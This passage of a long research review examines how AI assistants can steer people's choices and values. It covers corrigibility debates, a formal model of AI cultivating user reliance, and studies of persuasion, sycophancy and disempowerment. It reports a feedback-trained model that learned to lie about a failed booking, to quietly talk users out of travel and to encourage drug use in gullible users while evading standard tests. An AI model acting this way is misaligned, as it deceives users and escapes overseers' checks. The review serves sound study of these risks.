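He is more hopeful about weaker versions. *The limits of corrigibility* ends by suggesting that a system that has no motive to manipulate and is trained to give accurate information might influence people in a random walk rather than towards a goal. This answers part of the objection, because if an assistant tosses a coin to choose between two equally good explanations, its own aims don't determine where Ruth ends up, even if it knows where each explanation would lead. But a random walk can still take her far from where she started, and if most of the available explanations lean in one direction, a random choice will usually lean that way too.

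Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, replied that in some situations an AI may have no corrigible action and should say so. Armstrong accepted that this answered the valet case, but he found it hard to see how a powerful AI that can't avoid influencing people could follow such a rule and still do anything.

### Deferring to the principal about influence

The most useful replies concern what the person wants to happen to their own views. Paul Christiano's account of corrigibility had prompted Armstrong's essay, and in the comments Christiano argued that one should ask what the AI is trying to achieve. He wouldn't want an AI to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. If he asked the AI about its purpose and it admitted trying to change them, he would tell it to stop. If it lied, it would have to keep its story consistent under further questions.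 He thought that would be a much more blatant failure, so he hoped there would be no unclear cases between good behaviour and elaborate deception.

Armstrong answered that the truth can mislead too. A manipulative valet could truthfully say that he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will. The test also doesn't help much when the AI has to work out someone's vague preferences, as in the case of the charities.

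Another commenter, Wei Dai, described an AI that hides nothing from its user. It believes that the user ought to value something, says so, and asks permission to present the main arguments on both sides. But it gives too much weight to some kinds of moral argument, and in making the arguments easy to understand, it also makes them very convincing. The user can ask any number of questions, get honest answers, and still end up with a mistaken conviction. This seems to be the kind of unclear case that Christiano hoped to avoid.

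Christiano replied that people who think for themselves make moral mistakes too. He wanted an AI that influences its current user's values only in the way that user wants, so that the user is no worse off than after ordinary reflection. He also thought it plausible that shifts in work, schooling, family life and religion over the past few centuries had caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will.

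Dai objected that "what the current user wants" changes over time and that the AI can influence it. Small errors about how someone wants to be influenced could grow into large changes. Many people also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, so the AI's own tendencies would determine the result. Christiano agreed that these were open problems that corrigibility alone doesn't solve, though he considered them much less urgent.

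Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, thought the valet's corrigibility depended on motive. Steering the billionaire towards administrative costs would be corrigible if the reason was that the billionaire is frugal, but not if it was that those costs are easy to check. Ideally, the AI would tell the billionaire which approaches would convince him and ask which of them he endorsed.

Shah's suggestion seems the best response to the claim that no phrasing is neutral. Ruth doesn't need a neutral course if she can choose one knowing what it is likely to do to her. The assistant could use the same foresight that causes Armstrong's problem to tell her that the balanced course changes the values of about 40% of people like her, and that the other two change about 90%, one of them more enjoyably. If she then picked the charming course, it would be odd to call that manipulation.

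The assistant could still slant the warning, but a few forecasts give it less opportunity to steer Ruth than a year of lessons would, and an outsider could check the forecasts against what happened to earlier students. A bigger difficulty is that, after the charming course, Ruth might agree to a stronger one that she would have refused at the start. An assistant that deferred only to her present wishes would have no reason to object.

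## What happens when influence builds up over many conversations?

If Ruth trusts her assistant a little more after each course, the early courses affect how much influence the later ones have. A rule that judges one course at a time can miss this. In August 2026, Adam Oberman of McGill University modelled the problem in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. The AI in his model can only advise, so its control over what a person does depends on how often they follow its advice.

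### How reliance grows

In each round, the AI sends a message and the person acts. Reliance, written ε, is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice:

chance of an action = (1 − ε) × its chance under the person's own plan + ε × its chance under the advice

The second equation describes how reliance changes between rounds:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades in each round. The cultivation rate η is the fraction of the person's remaining independence that a message turns into reliance. It is zero for a plain answer and positive for a message that flatters the person or encourages dependence. Such a message can recommend what the person already planned to do and still make them more likely to follow the next recommendation.

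If η is 0.1 in every round and δ is 0.05, someone who starts with no reliance reaches 10% after one round and 18.5% after two. Reliance eventually settles at η/(η + δ), or two thirds. If reliance didn't fade, it would approach 100%.

### The value a person can guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by how well they could do even if the AI gave them the worst possible advice:

guaranteed value = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ)

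π is the person's own plan, σ is the AI's rule for choosing messages, and V is the total value the person can expect at the present level of reliance. For each plan, the formula finds the most damaging messages, and then it selects the plan that holds up best against them. If the right room is worth 1 on each visit and every other room is worth 0, the worst adviser always names a wrong door. The person can then guarantee 1 − ε per visit.

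Oberman proved that more reliance never increases this guarantee, whatever the person values. The proof assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, which is realistic for a chatbot. So an observer can tell, without knowing what someone wants, that growing reliance doesn't improve their guaranteed position. Option-preserving objectives are also meant to work without that knowledge.

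Even a little reliance can do a lot of harm when mistakes have lasting effects. The loss is guaranteed to be at most ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the degree of reliance and γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before it. If γ is 0.9 and the best possible result in each round is worth 1, the most a person can have in total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. With 5% reliance, the bound on the loss is 5, half of that total, because one bad step can spoil every later round.

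Oberman uses empowerment only as a sanity check because it has no connection to value. He wanted a measure that doesn't depend on guesses about which goals are likely, that reflects control and not luck, and that can express how much someone has lost. Empowerment meets the first two requirements but not the third, because a person who loses one bit of it might have lost everything they care about or only some useless switches.

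### A doorkeeper who leaves the doors open

A person's guaranteed value falls when an AI becomes able to steer them, even if it never does. Suppose an adviser always recommends the door that a person was already going to open, and the person comes to rely on it for 80% of visits. They still reach the right room every time, but they can guarantee it on only 20% of visits, because on the rest they would follow the adviser even if it began recommending the wrong door.

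Philip Pettit (2024) gives a similar example in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. All the doors in front of someone are open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will. The person can go wherever they like only because the doorkeeper allows it. On Pettit's view, called freedom as non-domination, this person is not free, just as a slave with a kindly master is not free. Oberman interprets high reliance as domination in this sense. Someone who takes whichever door the assistant names depends on its goodwill, even if the assistant doesn't control the doors.

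Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) had already applied Pettit's idea to superintelligent AI. He argued that if only an AI's own wishes kept it from harming people, those people would be like well-treated pets. Oberman's model doesn't require superintelligence, only a persuasive adviser and a habit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces to William Paley in 1785 the objection that non-domination is just another name for security against interference. If a kind master is almost certain to stay kind, the slave is fairly secure. Pettit replies that the slave still has a master, and that the remedy is to reduce the master's power or the slave's dependence on it, not to improve the master's character. Assuming the worst about an AI seems sensible when nobody can verify its motives. But it is a poor guide to everyday advice, because under that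 assumption a patient who relies on an excellent doctor has no better guarantee than one who relies equally on a quack. An AI trained only to maximise guaranteed value could gain by teaching people to ignore it, even if its advice was good.

The comparison with Pettit is also inexact. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because she controls the arrangement. People who follow a navigation app and can stop whenever they like seem to be in a similar position to Andrea. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes Pettit's earlier notion of "antipower", a person's ability to exercise power in return over those who govern their life. Oberman's model has no equivalent. Only the AI's messages and the passage of time change ε, so the model doesn't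 distinguish someone who has chosen to rely on an adviser from someone who can no longer choose otherwise.

### When does cultivating reliance pay?

Oberman's AI isn't trying to gain control. Its reward in each round is the user's approval:

reward = q + α × ε

Here q is the approval a message gets for its content, and α is the extra approval that full reliance would add. Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher. The most helpful answer has the highest q. A cultivating message is slightly less useful, so its q is lower by c.

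Starting from no reliance, and without fading, one cultivating message raises ε by η in every later round. The extra approval is worth

αη(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = αηγ/(1 − γ)

where γ now represents the AI's patience, the weight its training gives to each round relative to the one before. Cultivation pays if this is more than c, which means that

γ > c/(αη + c)

In Oberman's example, α is 1, the approval cost c is 0.1 and the cultivation rate η is 0.01, so the threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. If γ is 0.9, a cultivating message loses 0.1 and gains back only 0.09, so the AI just answers. If γ is 0.95, the message gains back 0.19, which is more than it loses.

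Each further message that cultivates reliance gains the AI less, because the person has less independence left to lose. With γ at 0.95, the AI would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice 47% of the time, and then give only plain answers. With γ at 0.99, it would continue for 229 rounds, until reliance reached 90%.

A short relationship can remove the incentive, because the message's benefits have less time to outweigh its drawbacks. The next table still uses γ = 0.95, under the assumption that reliance returns to zero after each session.

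| Length of session | Later approval from one cultivating message in the first round | Rounds the AI spends cultivating | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0.070 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 rounds | 0.097 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 0.102 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 rounds | 0.175 | 27 | 24% |
| No end | 0.190 | 64 | 47% |

The cost is 0.1 in every case, so the threshold falls between 15 and 16 rounds. A 16-round session contains only one cultivating message, so crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. But the AI's reward is the same in all five rows, and its behaviour changes only because the relationship lasts longer.

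These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If reliance faded by 5% each round, the threshold for γ would rise to c/(αη + c(1 − δ)), or about 0.952, and an AI with γ at 0.95 would never cultivate. The immediate loss from cultivating, c, matters even more. If c were zero, any AI that gave the next round any weight would gain by cultivating. People often like flattery, so a flattering message may well earn more approval than a plain one from the start, in which case even an AI that gave later rounds no weight would send it.

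### Caps and resets

Oberman divides a person's loss of power into three parts:

loss = cost of past steering + guarantee lost to reliance − value of the AI's actual help

The first part compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they could achieve alone now. The second compares what they could achieve alone now with what they can guarantee when relying on the AI as much as they do now. The third credits the AI if its messages are better than the worst it could send.

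A cap is an outside limit on reliance that the AI's messages can't change. For example, an employer might require staff to decide four cases in five without the assistant, so that ε can't exceed 0.2. This limits the second part of the loss however the AI behaves. In the corridor, the person would keep a guaranteed success rate of at least 80%. But the AI would still have an incentive to cultivate reliance, and the one in the corridor would push it up to the 20% limit.

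A reset returns reliance to a fixed level at regular intervals. In the example, a reset to zero every 15 rounds removes the AI's incentive to cultivate reliance. But it doesn't limit how fast reliance could grow within a session, and the safe interval depends on the cultivation rate. If each message converted 10% of the remaining independence into reliance, instead of 1%, the AI would have a reason to cultivate in any session longer than two rounds. If it did so throughout a 15-round session, reliance could reach 77%.

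Resets may also be hard to carry out. Oberman describes them as wiping memory, but deleting a chatbot's record of its user leaves the user's habit of deferring to it in place. A developer might find it easier to change what the AI gains from that habit. In this model, rewarding the AI only for approval within the current session would remove the incentive as well as a reset would, even if the user's reliance carried over to the next session.

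Neither safeguard undoes past steering. Suppose the student from the earlier example would rather keep studying, but every week her assistant urges her to take the permanent job in the family bakery. A cap holds her reliance at 5%, so she has a 36% chance of still being a student after 20 weeks and a 7% chance after a year. If each week of study is worth 1 to her, the bakery is worth 0 and γ is 0.95, the advice reduces her expected total from 20 to about 10.3. Resetting her reliance to zero after she takes the job doesn't help, because she can't leave it.

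The general bound doesn't help here either. With γ at 0.95, a 5% cap limits the loss to 0.05/0.05² = 20, which is everything she had. A 1% cap would limit it to 4. So how tight a cap must be to be useful depends on whether people can reverse the decisions they make on the AI's advice. A cap also restricts good advice as much as bad, and a reset gives up continuity that may be useful to the person.

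### People who think about the advice

The main model leaves out people who reason about advice before they act. Oberman points out that someone who can plan using the messages can guarantee at least as much as someone who ignores them. His upper bounds on the loss therefore still apply, though he leaves open whether such a person's guarantee always falls as reliance grows.

A more basic gap is that guaranteed value reflects obedience but not persuasion. Like channel capacity, it is a maximum, in this case over the person's possible plans. If ε is zero and the sales talk convinces someone that the first room is best, a better plan is still available to them, so their guaranteed value doesn't change. Pettit's idea of freedom is broader in this respect, because he counts misleading someone about an option as hindering their choice.

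Persuasion can also build up over many rounds. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from what a chatbot tells her. She starts out 50% sure of a false claim. In each round she states an opinion, and the more she believes the false claim, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence.

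If a user thinks the chatbot is impartial, one message in favour of the false claim raises her belief from 50% to 60%. That makes her more likely to state the claim again and receive more support for it. Twelve more messages for the claim than against it would make her over 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, users became at least 99% sure of the false claim significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became that sure.

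Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In 64% of rounds, at least one of the chatbot's two facts favours the false claim, whereas an impartial chatbot would report such a fact in 40% of rounds. Even users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and allowed for it correctly, remained vulnerable. Their position resembles that of the judge who understood the prosecutor's design, except that the chatbot agrees with whatever the user has just said instead of arguing for a fixed conclusion. The simulation shows that careful reasoning isn't a complete defence, but it doesn't show how often real people are misled.

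### Changing wants and fading skills

Oberman compares each person's later situation with their original values and leaves changes in those values to future work. An assistant that gradually turned a reader into a card player would therefore need a separate limit. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total change in a person's preferences and the change at each step, relative to a baseline such as the influence of a human tutor. This resembles the allowance of influence that Harms's reader suggested, but it also limits how fast preferences can change.

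The model also holds constant what people can do without the AI. In Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, people lose skills they no longer practise, and they delegate more when the AI performs better than they do:

change in skill = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in delegation = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

θ is the person's skill and θ_a the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates. Δ sets how quickly unused skills decay, and κ how quickly people adjust their habits. Practice raises skill through the first term in the first equation, and delegation lowers it through the second. The other equation compares the person's expected error with the AI's.

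Almost everyone in this model ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything. If Δ is 2 and the person and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5, the person loses their skill if they initially delegate more than a third of their tasks. If both start at 0.8, the person loses it if they initially delegate more than one task in nine. A better AI makes this loss more likely, although it has no incentive to make anyone dependent and may only be doing its job well. A reset can reduce the person's reliance on the AI, but they would have to regain the skill through practice.

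A single number for reliance is a simplification, since someone may trust an assistant with recipes but not with money. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses several separate measures to grade deference in real conversations, including dependence on the AI and reliance on its value judgements.

People also influence how much others rely on AI. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people who see colleagues accept an AI's answers without checking them come to regard this as normal and check less themselves. This is a particular problem for caps, because the people who set and enforce them may rely on the same AI.

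## How strongly do present AI systems steer people who are free to refuse?

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* uses a model of growing reliance to challenge the idea that an AI that can only give advice is safe because people can always ignore it. The paper has no data from real people, but recent experiments do. Other studies test how AI systems behave when they have something to gain from influencing someone.

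### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment groups then discussed it with one of 19 language models, instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated their agreement again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

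On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points towards the AI's position, compared with a control group. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

Some changes to the models made them much more persuasive than others:

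| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Sending whichever reply a second model predicts will persuade most (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

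Choosing among candidate replies made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Personal information about the listener mattered little, though people often worry about AI tailoring its arguments. The number of factual claims mattered much more, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in moral terms, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

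Persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations of this kind contained about 6.6 inaccurate claims each, compared with 0.9 in the average conversation.

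The falsehoods don't seem to be why people were persuaded, though. Telling one model to make up information increased its share of inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive. A rule against false statements, such as the truthfulness score in Nayebi's framework, might therefore leave most of this influence in place. Akbulut and colleagues cite separate experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI systems also persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

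These effects are large for a nine-minute conversation, but the participants were paid volunteers, and few people may want to argue about policy with a chatbot in their own time. The models were also instructed to persuade, so the figures show how much they can sway people when told to, not how much an ordinary assistant sways its users.

### Choosing between two funds

Changing someone's opinion isn't quite the same as changing which option they pick. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring the latter in their tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

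In the financial task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a riskier one. They then talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to favour one fund, and divided the money again. They could split it however they liked both times, so their empowerment was the same before and after the conversation. A comparison group read cards that argued just as one-sidedly for one fund.

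People who had talked to the chatbot were significantly more likely than those who had read the cards to switch to the favoured fund. They were also more likely to stake a small bonus on their new strategy. This is good evidence of choice steering because it includes an action as well as a stated preference.

One version of the chatbot was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The other was told only which option to favour and not to deceive anyone. In a similar task about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Another language model identified these tactics. It was reliable on clear cases but agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set of harder ones. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they got people to switch funds, and appeals to fear and guilt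 were associated with less change in people's views.

Participants didn't seem to suspect much. On a five-point scale, they gave both versions of the financial chatbot an average of 3.8 for the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

The results were weaker in a third task, about food supplements. The version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health made it repetitive, and that the cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, may have been unusually convincing. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

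Every group in the study saw one-sided information, so the study shows how much a conversation adds to the effect of biased cards, but not how far the chatbot moved people from what they would have chosen on their own.

### Learning to steer from users' approval

In both sets of experiments, somebody told the AI which way to steer people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows how a system can learn to steer without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

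In one scenario, a user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions it. The model soon learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This steers the user's choice without any obvious falsehood, and it would be much harder to detect than a fake booking.

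In another scenario, users described personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most of them rewarded sensible advice, but 2% were gullible and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise the gullible users from how they described themselves. It encouraged the harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. After this training, the model scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of it.

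These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Oberman's AI needed patience because cultivating reliance lowered its approval somewhat at first, whereas here the harmful answer got the better rating immediately. When Williams and colleagues tried longer conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

The researchers used only simulated users and deliberately made some of them exploitable. Their models were small even at the time, the largest having 27 billion parameters. The results show that models can learn to manipulate users in training if users reward it, but not whether real users do.

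### What happens in real conversations?

*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence on this question. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They counted people as disempowered to the extent that they had false beliefs about their situation, made value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or acted against their values.

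This is almost the opposite of measuring options. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values is empowered in this sense, despite having few options, while someone who has every option open but has been deceived about them is not.

The analysis mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or goes on to do. The most common serious problem was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Typically, the user wanted a theory confirmed and Claude confirmed it. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

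The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,000, someone appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some of these people had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In another 0.018%, or about one in 5,500, people had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and immediately regretted it. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would amount to about 48,000 cases.

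The true rates could be higher, because people may not notice a distortion or may never come back to report it. But the study has no comparison group, so these figures can't show how many beliefs or actions Claude caused. Someone who discusses a conspiracy with Claude might have believed in it just as firmly without Claude. A version of Claude also classified the conversations, although its ratings were usually close to human ones.

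In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when people had acted against their values, probably because many of them had come to regret it. A developer may therefore learn from ratings about advice that people regret, but not about deception they haven't noticed.

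Besides user ratings, developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like and rewards the assistant accordingly. *Who's in Charge?* tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answer that the preference model scored highest, from up to 32 per prompt, barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This is less worrying than the result for the model trained on simulated ratings, but the preference model did little to correct the problem.

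Among the conversations users had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why. Claude had changed over that time, but the people who left ratings, or their willingness to discuss personal problems, may also have changed.

Many of the users in these conversations asked Claude to decide something for them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 models respond to such requests. It contains 500 simulated messages for each of six behaviours that it treats as supporting a person's agency. In one set, the user asks the model to make an important life decision and says they will act on the answer. The models scored 39.2% on average for leaving the decision to the user. They typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Among OpenAI's models, scores ranged from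 48.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-4.1-Mini.

A low score suggests that an AI will usually choose for people who want it to. It doesn't mean that the model is manipulative, because a recommendation can be exactly what someone needs.

### Evidence about changed values

There is much less evidence of value shaping. *Who's in Charge?* found many conversations in which people asked Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was abusive or whether they themselves had behaved badly. They rarely pushed back against the answers. But in the sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found none in which they could tell that someone had made a value judgement that wasn't their own.

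That result is only slightly reassuring. The method depended on people recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone who had come to hold new values, like the reader who now enjoys playing cards, would have no reason to complain. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would have missed a change that took months.

In Sturgeon and colleagues' Avoid Value Manipulation test, a simulated user cares strongly about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scores well if it accepts the unusual value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit. The average score was 42.1%. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most across all six behaviours tested, but they did worst on this test, at 25.1%.

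The benchmark scores what a model writes in a single reply and doesn't measure whether the reply changes anyone's values. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values partly to avoid triggering the models' safety training, so the scores may not carry over to religion or politics. It is also debatable whether a model should go along with someone who would give up a good salary for a palindrome, since a friend might well object. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

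Scoring the replies involves judgement. A language model graded them, and 468 people graded a sample. The model's scores agreed moderately well with the average human score, and more closely than individual people's scores did.

The political experiments might have changed some people's values, but they weren't designed to detect this. They measured how strongly people supported a policy, but not why. Someone whose support for a new tax grows may have learned what it would pay for or started to care more about equality. The strong effect of factual claims suggests, but doesn't show, that changed beliefs explain much of the shift. To observe value shaping directly, researchers would have to survey people's values before they used an assistant and again long afterwards, and compare the changes with those in people who hadn't used one.

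### What did the empowerment experiments record?

None of the language models in these studies had an option-preserving objective, so the results can't show whether such an objective would increase or reduce steering. Experiments with assistants trained to increase human empowerment could have tested this, but they did not measure steering.

In the spacecraft experiment by Du and colleagues, the game placed each landing site at random and marked it with flags, so the 20 pilots had no destination of their own for the computer to influence. The study compared their landings and opinions with and without an empowerment reward for the computer, but did not report a landing rate for the same people flying alone.

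That comparison is available only for the simulated pilots. One of them, which used the wrong control 30% of the time, landed on 11.6% of its flights when flying alone, 8.5% with the ordinary computer and 30.7% with the empowering one. The empowering computer clearly improved its ability to land, but the simulated pilots didn't choose where to land either.

The human pilots reported some loss of control. They rated how strongly they agreed that the computer often overrode useful commands, on a seven-point scale where 7 meant strong agreement. The average was 4.5 for the empowering version and 5.35 for the other version, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The pilots' comments suggested that the empowering version made the craft steadier but gave them less control over sideways movement.

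*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured an assistant's influence more directly, but on a bystander. Its simulations placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with boxes and walls. The assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, measured as realised information. The researchers checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than it did with an assistant that acted at random.

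Depending on what the assistant could do, this happened in 27% to 56% of the layouts. Sometimes the assistant occupied the square the bystander was trying to reach. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did more harm, particularly when it could freeze the bystander in place. With that ability, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of the cases tested, but the user reached fewer goals.

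This is useful evidence that empowering one person can take power from another. It can't show whether an assistant steers people's choices, because the program assigned both simulated people their goals and they always planned a route towards them. The assistant could get in their way but couldn't persuade them to go elsewhere.

Neither study compared what people chose with the assistant to what they chose without it. The cooking experiments described earlier used a simulated partner, and the 18 people who tried a language model trained for empowerment compared it with another assistant.

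Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the financial task. They might ask some participants to save for a car they need next year and others for a retirement decades away, so that a different fund suits each group. Some participants would choose alone, some with an ordinary assistant, and some with an assistant trained to preserve their options. The researchers could then see whether each assistant helped both groups find the right fund or drew everyone towards the same one. Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people choosing one fund, it would need nearly 400 people in each group compared.
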